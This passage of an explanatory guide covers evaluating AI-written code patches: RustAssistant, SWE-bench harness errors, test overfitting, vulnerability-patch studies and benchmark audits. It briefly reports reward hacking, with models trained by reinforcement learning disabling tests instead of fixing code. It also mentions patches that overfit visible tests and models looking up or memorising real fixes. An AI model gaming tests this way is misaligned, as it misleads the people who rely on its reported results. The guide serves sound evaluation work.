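An array's length must be known at compile time, so the last line stops compiling if `const` is removed from `slots`. Compiling the library would not produce this error, because the caller is in a different project. The researchers found similar cases with `mut` (which lets a value change) and `pub` (which makes an item available outside its module).

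Another commit needed a guarantee that a type's size is known during compilation. The developers followed the compiler's suggestion to add that requirement to one method. GPT-4 added it to the whole trait, Rust's term for a set of methods that different types can implement. This prevents types without a known size from implementing the trait, even if they never needed that method.

At the start of the paper, Deligiannis and Mehrotra say their goal is for fixes to keep the code's "intended semantics". They describe the 29 as reasonable fixes that do not match the programmer's intent. Whether these fixes are correct depends on whether the interface was part of the requirement, and for a public library it usually is. The researchers suggest telling the model to try the stricter keywords first, which might move some of these fixes into the matching category.

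### Clippy as the only judge

To see whether RustAssistant worked on more than compiler errors, the researchers ran Clippy on the latest code of the ten most widely used packages and collected 346 warnings. They compared RustAssistant's fixes, generated with GPT-4, with Clippy's own automatic fixes.

| Lint category | Warnings | Removed by Clippy's auto-fix | Removed by RustAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
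| `pedantic` | 291 | 76 | 208 |
| `complexity` | 34 | 17 | 31 |
| `style` | 21 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 346 | 109 (31.5%) | 259 (74.9%) |

RustAssistant removed 2.4 times as many warnings as Clippy's auto-fix, but this compares only their coverage. Clippy's auto-fix applies only `MachineApplicable` edits, and RustAssistant had no such restriction. Its prompt also did not forbid `allow` attributes, so silencing a warning would have counted as fixing it.

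The researchers did not check whether the 259 fixes preserved behaviour, even though these were the easiest programs in the study to check. The original code compiled and ran, so they could have run the existing tests before and after each fix, or compared the two versions directly. They acknowledge this and say that someone would need to run the tests or inspect the fixes by hand before claiming that the tool is ready for Clippy errors. The 6.7% rate from the commits can't be applied to these fixes, because fixing a compiler error and tidying up working code are different tasks. An evaluator would have to audit a sample of the 259 to get a rate for lint fixes.

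### What the researchers list as threats, and what they leave out

Deligiannis and Mehrotra list the manual grading among the threats to the study's validity. They respond that multiple evaluators followed a structured process and reached a consensus. The paper does not report how many evaluators there were, whether they had built the tool, or how often they agreed before discussing a case. Only nine commits are in the changed-behaviour category, so a few different verdicts would change the rate considerably. If a second group of graders moved five of the 29 same-behaviour commits into that category, the rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.4%.

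The graders also relied on what the paper calls the best of their estimation. The paper doesn't report running the projects' own tests on the 134 repaired commits, although the code compiled by then. Those tests could have caught some grading mistakes, particularly among the fixes presumed good.

The models may also have seen the answers during training. The researchers say that, as far as they know, the fixes never appeared online next to the compiler errors, and that only the corrected code might appear in a later version of the project. But the graders used later versions of the project as their standard for a match, so a model that had memorised that code would have had an advantage in this category. Memorised fixes are still correct, but they make the results a poor guide to how the tool would do on private or newly written code.

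The researchers also worry that their hand-written tests might not capture the right property, but say they designed the tests independently of the tool. They add that the results may not carry over to other datasets and that OpenAI could change its models without notice.

The ICSE version, *RustAssistant* (Deligiannis, Lal and colleagues, 2025), has a new title and a fifth author, Rishi Poddar. Its abstract still gives a peak accuracy of roughly 74%, and it now lists the dataset as a contribution, whereas the preprint only mentioned plans to release it. Some of the counts may have changed slightly. Aktagon's *RustAssistant* (2026), a secondary summary, reports fixes for 252 of the 270 small programs and 37 of the 50 from Stack Overflow, while the count for commits is still 134.

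### Newer Rust results that check behaviour

Later work on Rust more often treats compilation as a step towards success. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces the largest test of this kind, Rust-SWE-bench, built from 500 real issues in 34 Rust projects. It works like SWE-bench, with the developers' tests hidden from the system. Among earlier multilingual benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual had 43 Rust tasks and Multi-SWE-bench had 239.

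The best existing system, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 3.7, resolved 106 of the tasks (21.2%). The researchers' own system, RustForger, resolved 28.6% with the same model. That model dates from early 2025 and current models are much stronger, so these figures don't show what AI can do now. They also can't be compared directly with RustAssistant's 74%, because most tasks in Rust-SWE-bench require a bug fix or a new feature, and the developers' own patches edited 140 lines on average (the median was about 40).

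RustForger's main addition is help with reproducing the issue. It sets up a small separate project where the model can write a failing test, and it can record which functions run. When the researchers switched off reproduction in OpenHands, the resolution rate fell by 42%. Even with it on, OpenHands reproduced only 55.5% of the issues. In 35.5% of the failures, the test did not exercise the reported behaviour at all, so passing it is no evidence that a patch fixes the issue.

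Rust-SWE-bench counts a compilation error as a failed test, which is reasonable but makes one kind of false reject more likely. As in the pylint case, the developers' tests may call a function not named in the issue. In Rust, one such call stops every test in the file from compiling. Xiang and colleagues checked by hand that the issues were clear and the tests meaningful, which should have removed some of these tasks.

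Translation from C to Rust shows the gap between compiling and behaving correctly more directly, because the C program shows what the Rust version should do. In *SafeTrans* (2025), a model repaired its own translations using the compiler's error messages, much as RustAssistant does. Qwen2.5-Coder got 1,090 of 1,743 failed translations to compile (62.5%), but its pass rate was only 23.4%. *SafeTrans* concludes that models often lose track of the original program's purpose. *CRUST-Bench* (2025), another translation benchmark, reports build and test results separately. Repeated self-repair improved both, but giving the models information about the tests could make results worse, apparently because they made bolder changes that introduced new compilation errors.

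The same problem appears with checkers stricter than the compiler. *AkiraRust* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses undefined behaviour in `unsafe` Rust, meaning operations whose outcome the language does not define. Miri, a tool that runs a program and looks for such operations, can confirm that a fault is gone. But Jiang and colleagues found that earlier repair systems often produced fixes that passed Miri's checks but departed from what the code was meant to do. For example, if a program allocates memory with one alignment and frees it with another, changing either alignment removes the fault, but the right choice depends on what the developer wanted.

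They report about 92% semantic correctness for their own system, AkiraRust. One of its components infers the intended behaviour from the code, generates tests for it and uses them to judge each repair. Its reported accuracy is 85%, which sounds better than it is:

| | Flagged as abnormal | Accepted as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Actually abnormal | 78% | 10% |
| Actually normal | 5% | 7% |

Since 88% of the cases were abnormal, a checker that flagged everything would have been more accurate than the component. Of the 17% the component accepted, more than half were abnormal. These proportions would be better on a set with more correct repairs, but on these figures the component is more useful for sending a repair back for another attempt than for approving one.

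## Running the project's existing tests

Most projects already have a test suite, with expected results that the developers wrote, so running it is usually the easiest way to see how a patched program behaves. How strongly a pass supports the patch's correctness depends on what the tests check and whether the AI system could run them while working on the patch.

### The procedure

Evaluators run the same test suite on several versions of the program because results from the patched version are hard to interpret without results from the unpatched one.

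1. Fix the environment. Every run should use the same compiler, dependency versions, operating system and build settings, usually inside a container, which packages them together. In Rust, `Cargo.lock` records the exact version of each dependency, and a `rust-toolchain.toml` file can pin the compiler.
2. Run the suite on the unpatched code, including any tests that the developers added with their own fix.
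3. Apply the reference patch, if there is one, and run the suite again.
4. Apply the candidate patch to a fresh copy of the unpatched code and run the same command. If the candidate edited any tests, put the originals back first.
5. Record each test by name as passed, failed, skipped, timed out or errored.

The fourth step is harder in Rust because unit tests often sit in the same file as the code they test, as in the shipping example, so restoring the whole file would undo the patch.

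The second and third steps show how to use each test:

| Unpatched code | Reference patch | Use in judging the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reproduction test, which the candidate should pass |
| Passes | Passes | Regression test, which the candidate should pass |
| Passes | Fails | None until someone finds out why |
| Fails | Fails | None |

A test that passes on the old code and fails with the reference patch usually expects behaviour the developers meant to change, but the reference patch may also have broken something. Tests that fail on both versions often need something the environment lacks, such as a network connection. Without a reference patch, the evaluator has to read the requirement to sort the failures.

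Some tests are flaky, meaning they can both pass and fail on identical code. For *PatchBench*, a benchmark of security fixes for C and C++ programs, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the reference version three times on each generated input and discarded any input whose output varied. Three runs reliably catch only the flakiest tests, since a test that fails one time in ten will pass all three 73% of the time.

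The five outcomes in the last step need separate labels because only a pass is evidence for the patch, and only some of the others are evidence against it. A skipped test isn't evidence either way. A timeout may come from an infinite loop, like the one in the 2025 outage, or from a busy machine. Errors can also hide other results. Rust's standard test runner runs many tests in one process, so if a patch causes a stack overflow in one test, the process crashes and the remaining tests produce no results, and an evaluator who counted only the tests marked "failed" would find none.

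### What a passing suite has checked

Reproduction and regression results need separate reporting because a combined pass rate hides the reproduction result, which is more important. On a SWE-bench task with one reproduction test and the median 51 regression tests, an empty patch passes 51 of the 52 tests, or 98%. Benchmarks may also leave out tests that would show damage to other behaviour. The PatchDiff study found that some patches accepted on SWE-bench fail the developers' wider suite.

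Coverage tools report which lines of a program ran during the tests. They can show that no test reached the patched code, but reaching a line is different from checking its result. Here is a test that runs the shipping function on a large order:

```rust
#[test]
fn large_order() {
    let _ = shipping(80);
}
```

The test discards the function's answer, so it passes whether shipping costs 0, 5 or 5,000, and fails only if the function panics. The two original shipping tests check their results and run every line of the `==` patch, but still miss the orders it breaks. *TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for tests that AI systems write from bug reports, scores whether a test goes from failing to passing separately from how much of the changed code it covers.

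A SWE-bench task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, shows the same gap in a real project. The issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. The developers' test had missing values in both. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch by an IBM system that passed this test but stopped with an error when only x had a missing value. The patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then required both to have the same length. From the code, it also looks as if the patch would pair up the wrong values without raising an error if x and y each had one missing value, in different rows.

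### Errors in the harness

The harness is the set of scripts that runs the tests and records their results. A small mistake can make it report success when no tests ran. For example, the command `cargo test order_of_fity`, which is missing a letter, matches no test, prints `test result: ok` and exits with code 0.

Other faults come from the design of the test setup. Qi and colleagues found one in the GenProg experiments, where the program under repair was sometimes the PHP interpreter. Wu and colleagues note that the setup used the patched interpreter to help evaluate its own tests, so a patch that damaged the interpreter could also make the test results wrong.

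SWE-bench had a less visible problem. Its harness works out which tests passed by searching the printed log for text patterns, with a separate parser for each project. Some tests in Django, a Python web framework, print their result over two lines:

```text
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The parser took the text before `... ok` as the test's name and recorded a pass for "Regression for #9362". In another Django task it misread 55 tests. The benchmark's lists of tests that a patch must pass had the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues found errors in the lists for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark, and for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a test is missing from the list, a patch can break it and still count as a success.

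They corrected the parser and the lists, then regraded patches that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Without any new tests, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified changed from passed to failed. They also used GPT-4o to write extra tests and flagged any task where a candidate and the reference patch gave different results. Two of the researchers reviewed those differences by hand.

| Wrong patches previously recorded as passing | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
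|---|---|---|
| Exposed by the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Exposed by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Exposed by either | 176 | 169 |

The totals imply that 58 patches on Lite failed both checks, compared with only two on Verified. So on Verified, almost as many wrong patches went undetected because of the parser as because of missing tests, with almost no overlap between the two groups.

Because the audit started from passing patches, it could find false accepts but not false rejects. Harnesses also produce false rejects, and have even recorded copies of the reference patch as failing.

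The corrections moved most scores on Verified by only about one percentage point, but that was enough to change 11 of 45 places in its ranking. Amazon's system had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%.

An evaluator can test a harness by giving it patches with known answers. An empty patch should fail every reproduction test, and the reference patch should pass every required test. Both checks could miss the Django fault, because the wrong name appeared in both the results and the list of required tests. Comparing the recorded names with the test runner's list, which `cargo test -- --list` prints in Rust, would have revealed the fault.

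### Tests the model could see or run

A test is weaker evidence if the system used it to choose the patch. Suppose each wrong patch has a one in ten chance of passing an incomplete test. If a system tries 15 wrong patches and keeps any that passes, it has a 79% chance of ending up with one, assuming the attempts are independent. The result looks the same as a pass on the first attempt, so the evaluator needs to know how the system chose the patch.

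*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., November 2025) measured this effect on the 449 Python tasks in TDD-Bench Verified, which come from SWE-bench Verified. The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old when the paper appeared. For each task, one tool wrote a patch, and another used the same model to write a reproduction test from the issue. The researchers then checked the patches against the developers' tests, which neither tool had seen.

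When a patch failed its generated test, the model had up to 15 rounds of refinement. In each round, it received the test, the changed functions and the logs, and selected either the code or the test to edit. The loop kept an edit if it improved a score that gave equal weight to whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and what share of the changed lines it covered.

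| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed only after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| Passed in total | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

More than half of the additional patches that passed after refinement were therefore wrong. Part of the increase probably reflects harder tasks, since the easier ones had already passed. Refinement also gave Claude a net gain of only five correct patches, because one of its eight successes after refinement had been correct from the start, and refinement broke two other patches that had been correct.

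In one Django task, for example, the admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked one ordinary value. The refined patch displayed that value correctly, but replaced anything it could not convert to JSON with the placeholder for an empty field. The developers' tests included such a value and checked that the page showed it.

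Faulty generated tests may have caused some of the failures. The researchers did not try to separate bad patches from bad tests, and Claude had edited the test in four of its 22 late passes. A model that misreads an issue may make the same mistake in both the patch and the test, so a test written by the same model is not an independent check, even if the repair process never uses it.

Hiding the test's text did not solve the problem. When Claude learned only whether the test had passed, 13 of 18 late passes were wrong. With the extra debugging hints removed as well, 8 of 14 were wrong. The samples are too small to rank these versions, but they support Wu and colleagues' view that a clean separation means withholding both the tests and their results until the system has chosen its final patch.

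The researchers also tried showing the models the developers' new tests. Among patches that passed those tests, 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%) broke a regression test. These rates are much lower than those for generated tests, so good reproduction tests help, but they can't replace running the regression tests.

A system with access to the test files can also tamper with them. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which rewarding models for successful results (reinforcement learning) led them to disable tests instead of improving the code. Restoring the original tests before the final run guards against this.

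Withholding tests during the repair does not help if the model learned the fix in training. On SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of public vulnerabilities, Shen and colleagues found that 22% to 28% of patches from three AI agents (systems that can run tools as well as write code) closely resembled the developers' patches. They treat this as a sign of memorisation, but some of the matches may be cases with one obvious fix, as with RustAssistant's missing braces. Similarity alone isn't enough to tell these cases from memorised fixes.

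### Re-running the one known failing input

A report of a security flaw often includes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. Rerunning this input on the patched code is a reproduction test with a single case, and agents usually have the input while they work.

Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the program then read an ordinary value as an array and crashed. The developers corrected the constant, whereas an AI agent added a check where the crash happened. With the agent's patch, the supplied input no longer caused a crash, but a similar call elsewhere still did. If the first argument was an array, the program passed the new check and continued with the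 wrong arguments.

PatchBench measures how often such patches get through. It contains 213 tasks from 32 projects, and the checks go well beyond the supplied input. A patch must also stop related inputs from crashing the program, give the same output as the reference version on harmless inputs, and pass the project's unit tests. The three best of 11 agents did as follows:

| Agent | Stops the supplied crash | Stops all the crashes tested | Passes every check |
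|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

On 38% of the tasks, the best agent's patch stopped the supplied crash but failed another check. That share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary bugs, because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash. The models were among the strongest available in mid-2026, although newer ones have since appeared. Raising the spending limit of $5 per task by up to five times barely changed the results.

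In August 2026, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* reported even lower success rates. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at 1Password, used ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to generate 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws in software including Chrome and the Linux kernel. The developers' fix for each flaw had changed several files, functions or code paths. The researchers excluded 400 patches because the model appeared to have looked for the real fix.

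In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches fixed the flaw cleanly, and 20.1% fixed it but altered other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous operation without removing the operation itself. In Spring AI, a Java library, user input could reach a component that ran it as code. Both models often escaped selected characters in the input, which may stop the known attack but not a differently written one. The right fix was to replace the component with a restricted version.

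These patches look much better when the known exploit is the only check, as a later review by the security company Trail of Bits shows. Wheeler reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches reviewed (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. The 26.0% figure comes from a different set of 6,080 patches, so subtracting one rate from the other would be misleading. Trail of Bits also warns that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

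The 26.0% is also a poor estimate of what a careful user would get. The average includes prompts with deliberately wrong guidance, and Wheeler notes that some prompts forbade testing. With wrong guidance, the clean-fix rate was about 15%. The rate with correct guidance is unclear because TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reported 65% in August, whereas 1Password's post, which mentions an October update to the paper, now gives 31%.

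The grading is a further weakness, because the two models graded their own and each other's patches. A hostile critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, points out that, by the paper's own account, these grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. It also says that the reference patch for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in the next commit. Of 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. An evaluator can guard against this by checking for later corrections to a reference patch before using it as the standard.

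## Writing tests by hand

When the existing tests don't cover the behaviour that a patch changes, an evaluator has to write new ones and work out each expected result from the requirement. These tests are meant to measure correctness, but they directly measure whether the patch agrees with the evaluator's reading of the requirement, which could be wrong. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the property it is meant to measure.

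### How the author's reading decides the verdict

Deligiannis and colleagues wrote this small program to trigger error E0368, which the Rust compiler reports when an operator like `<<=` doesn't work on a type:

```rust
pub fn get_value() -> f64 {
    let mut val: f64 = 7.0;
    val <<= 2.0;
    val
}
```

The Rust operator `<<=` shifts the bits of a whole number to the left. Rust does not allow it on an `f64`, a floating-point number, which can have a fractional part. Each place shifted doubles the number, so shifting 7 by two places gives 28. GPT-4 replaced the shift with a multiplication but kept the constant 2.0, so the function returned 14. The researchers thought the constant should have become 4.0, and the patch failed their test.

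Theirs is the more natural reading, because a programmer who shifts by two normally wants to multiply by four. But someone who writes `2.0` next to a floating-point number might have wanted to double it and picked the wrong operator. Running the original program cannot settle the matter, because it never compiled. The researchers also mention another possible repair, which is to use the whole-number type `u32` so that the shift becomes legal. Here is how the three repairs do on two tests that someone might write:

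| Repair | Returns | `assert_eq!(get_value(), 28.0)` | `assert_eq!(get_value(), 14.0)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `val *= 2.0` | 14.0 | fails | passes |
| `val *= 4.0` | 28.0 | passes | fails |
| Use `u32` throughout and shift by 2 | 28 | does not compile | does not compile |

The `u32` repair returns the number the researchers wanted but fails a test that compares the result with `28.0`, because Rust does not allow a comparison between an integer and a floating-point number. A test that used `get_value() as f64` would accept both repairs that return 28. The test's author therefore decides both which number is correct and whether its type matters.

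Deligiannis and colleagues count a fix as preserving semantics if the fixed program passes its test. This is defensible for the 270 small programs, since the researchers wrote them and know what each was meant to do. But RustAssistant's prompt did not include the test, so the score also depends on how well the model guesses the intended behavior. For the 50 Stack Overflow programs, the researchers had to infer what the person asking the question wanted.

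### Tests that are too weak or too strict

A test is too weak if it accepts wrong patches and too strict if it rejects valid ones. Tests that are too strict usually require a detail that isn't in the task description.

A LessWrong post from February 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives an example of a weak test from the forum software NodeBB. The task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

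Some tests are both too weak and too strict because their expected value is wrong. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an operator called `IsNotOneOf`. Its developers had mistakenly made it behave exactly like `IsOneOf`, and their test expects it to return `false` for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, even though 3 is not in the list. They later corrected the operator, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a correct patch fails and a patch that repeats the mistake passes.

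The post's author checked 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with help from Claude and found that lenient tests were among the most common problems. The random sample avoids the bias of an audit that starts from failures, but the individual verdicts depend heavily on Claude's analysis.

### OpenAI's two audits

Tests by a project's own developers have these faults because, as OpenAI explains, developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change, with its discussion) to validate that one change. They also often agree on details along the way that never reach the original description. The tests work well for the project but can be a poor standard for judging someone else's solution.

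OpenAI audited two benchmarks built from such tests in 2026:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for reviewing them | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | an automated filter flagged them |
| Engineers per task | at least six | five |
| Judged flawed | 82 (59.4%) | 249 by engineers, 200 by the agent pipeline |
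| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 34.1% and 27.4% |

#### SWE-bench Verified

In the February audit, a second team checked every problem an engineer reported. OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 tasks had tests that enforced particular implementation details, such as the function name `get_annotation` in the pylint case. Another 18.8% had tests for functionality the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

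Tests can check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention, as in one task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The developers fixed three separate issues with one function in a single pull request, and their tests cover all three. The benchmark's description includes only one, in which the function misses zero as a solution to certain equations. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

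These faults remained after experts screened 1,699 tasks to select the 500. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, but the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and in July OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task.

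OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the prompt does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

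Low-coverage tests cause false accepts, while the other faults mainly cause false rejects. In one task with a misleading prompt, the example output begins with one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the example exactly will fail.

The agent pipeline judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken overall and withdrew its recommendation. Both counts could be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no deeper review.

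The two reviews also differed on what was wrong with the tasks. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the fault types that the agent pipeline assigned. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports this figure as the rate at which the two sides agreed, but it measures overlap in fault types, not agreement on whether a task was broken. It may also overstate how well independent reviewers would agree, because the engineers could consult the pipeline's analysis after forming a first opinion. The engineers also chose several fault types for one task more often than the agents did.

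A more detailed prompt can make a strict test fair. SWE-Bench Pro tries this by adding a list of requirements based on the reference patch. According to the LessWrong post, these lists often go far beyond what the tests check, so a patch can fail to meet several stated requirements and still pass.

### Using wrong patches to improve the tests

A direct way to find out what a test suite misses is to write wrong patches and see which ones pass. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, automated this for SWE-bench Verified. The first author also led the UTBoost study. Their system, SWE-ABS, uses GPT-5 to write the tests, but a person could follow the same steps:

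1. Write extra tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. Then review them for anything tied to the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosen it.
2. Find the code that the patch affects by program slicing. Starting from the changed lines, the tool follows values back to the lines that produce them and forward to the lines that use them, staying within the same function or class. Add tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
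3. Write mutants, which here are variants of the reference patch that should be wrong but still pass the developers' tests.
4. Decide whether each mutant really behaves differently from the reference patch. SWE-ABS takes a majority vote of three language models, and its verdicts matched human ones on 98 of 100 sampled mutants.
5. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, add a test that rejects it. If an equivalent one fails, loosen the test responsible.

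Astropy, an astronomy library, can read a data format in which the word NO marks a missing value, regardless of case. The reference patch converts the word to uppercase before comparing it, but one mutant accepts only `NO` and `no`. The developers' tests used only those two spellings, so the mutant passed.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the top 30 systems on the benchmark's ranking. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. UTBoost's extra tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

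Most of the benefit came from the first tests and from the mutants. The first tests alone exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Covering the remaining lines of the slice raised the number of tasks to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251.

#### How many of the rejections are right

When Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the reference patch, even though GPT-5 had already reviewed its tests for this fault. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of all the patches. The lower figure is safer because it doesn't depend on the corrections being right.

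The paper reports a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is a share of tasks (53 out of 500) and doesn't measure what share of the rejected patches were valid.

Loosening a test is also harder than it looks. In another astropy task, the developers replaced a confusing error message, and GPT-5 first wrote a test that required an exact message. Its looser version checks that the message contains "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of the two columns. A message such as "the first column must be 'time', not 'flux'" would be clear but still fail, because it lacks "expected" and "found".

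Even in the paper's main example of a weak test, whether the patches are wrong depends on how one reads the task. Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The developers' test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses passwords that are not text, such as numbers, and all 25 patches fail it. Rejecting them is correct if Django should accept a numeric password, but the paper's summary of the task does not mention one. An evaluator would need to check Django's documentation or ask its developers.

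### Checking a test before trusting it

An evaluator can test a test by running it on code whose correct verdict is already known.

1. Write the test from the requirement before seeing the patch. For each expected value, note the sentence of the requirement that it comes from. If there is no such sentence, ask the project's developers or leave the value out.
2. Confirm that a reproduction test fails on the old code, and that it fails at the assertion about the bug. A misspelt function name also makes a test fail. If the old code does not compile, as with RustAssistant's programs, every test fails on it and this step shows nothing.
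3. Confirm that the test accepts several valid patches that work in different ways. It helps if different people write them without seeing the reference patch. Trying the `u32` repair, for example, would reveal that a comparison with `28.0` also enforces a type.
4. Confirm that the test rejects patches known to be wrong. Failed attempts by AI systems are a good source. For Rust, the tool cargo-mutants makes small changes to a program and reports those that no test detects.

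For the shipping rule, step 1 might produce this test, with values on both sides of the threshold:

```rust
#[test]
fn follows_the_shipping_rule() {
    for (total, cost) in [(0, 5), (49, 5), (50, 0), (51, 0), (80, 0)] {
        assert_eq!(shipping(total), cost, "order of {total}");
    }
}
```

The other steps compare it with the two original tests:

| Condition for free shipping | Correct | Original two tests | New test |
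|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` (old code) | no | reject | rejects at 50 |
| `total >= 50` | yes | accept | accepts |
| `total / 50 > 0` | yes | accept | accepts |
| `total == 50` | no | accept | rejects at 51 |
| `total >= 40` | no | accept | rejects at 49 |

The new test classifies all five versions correctly. It would still accept a patch that charged for an order of exactly 60, so the result applies only to the kinds of mistake the evaluator thought to try.

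#### How hard the last two steps are

On real projects, it is much harder to accept every valid patch and reject every wrong one than to reproduce a bug. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured this for tests that AI systems write from issue descriptions. Their benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages. For each task, they collected patches from many AI systems and ran the official tests to label them, which gave 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches in total. The best of 12 systems, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did as follows:

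| What the generated tests did | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch | 59.29% |
| Rejected every incorrect patch | 47.66% |
| Accepted every correct patch | 28.59% |
| All of these | 9.21% |

An evaluator who checked the tests against only the old code and the reference patch would have trusted them for about 367 tasks. Only 57 of those test suites also classified every other patch correctly.

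On average, the system's tests rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones. On the part of the benchmark taken from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, they rejected 96.82% of incorrect patches and accepted 34.26% of correct ones. An evaluator should report both rates, since a test that always fails would reject every incorrect patch.

The 9.21% is low partly because the standard is strict. Each task has about 133 patches on average, and one wrong verdict fails the whole task. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks whose bugs most systems could reproduce easily, so ordinary tasks should give better results. The study covers AI-written tests, and careful engineers might do better or worse.

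The labels are a bigger problem. The benchmark labels a patch "correct" if it passes the official tests, which only shows that it is plausible in the sense used here. Lu and colleagues tried to exclude tasks with poor official tests, using a language model and then a manual review, but some doubtful cases remain. One concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address. Unlike the official tests, the generated test didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also rejected a patch labelled correct, because it required an error when the setting was empty. The issue mentions neither requirement, so the generated test was too strict about the empty setting, and the official tests may have been too strict about the order.

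### What independence from the tool protects against

Deligiannis and colleagues designed their tests independently of RustAssistant's implementation, which helps prevent tests that favour the tool. Someone who has seen a tool handle floating-point numbers poorly might leave them out of the tests, or might copy an expected value from the tool's output without checking it.

Someone who writes tests independently of the tool can still misread the requirement, try too few inputs or enforce an unstated detail. The people who wrote the NodeBB and pylint tests had no AI system in mind, but their tests still gave wrong results for AI-written patches.

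Wu and colleagues recommend recording several kinds of independence separately, because a test can have one kind and lack another. A hidden test is independent of the repair process, but its author may share the model's misreading of the issue, or the model may have been trained on the project's later code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that it considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Remembering Django's history helped the model pass, because an equally good patch with a different parameter name would have failed.

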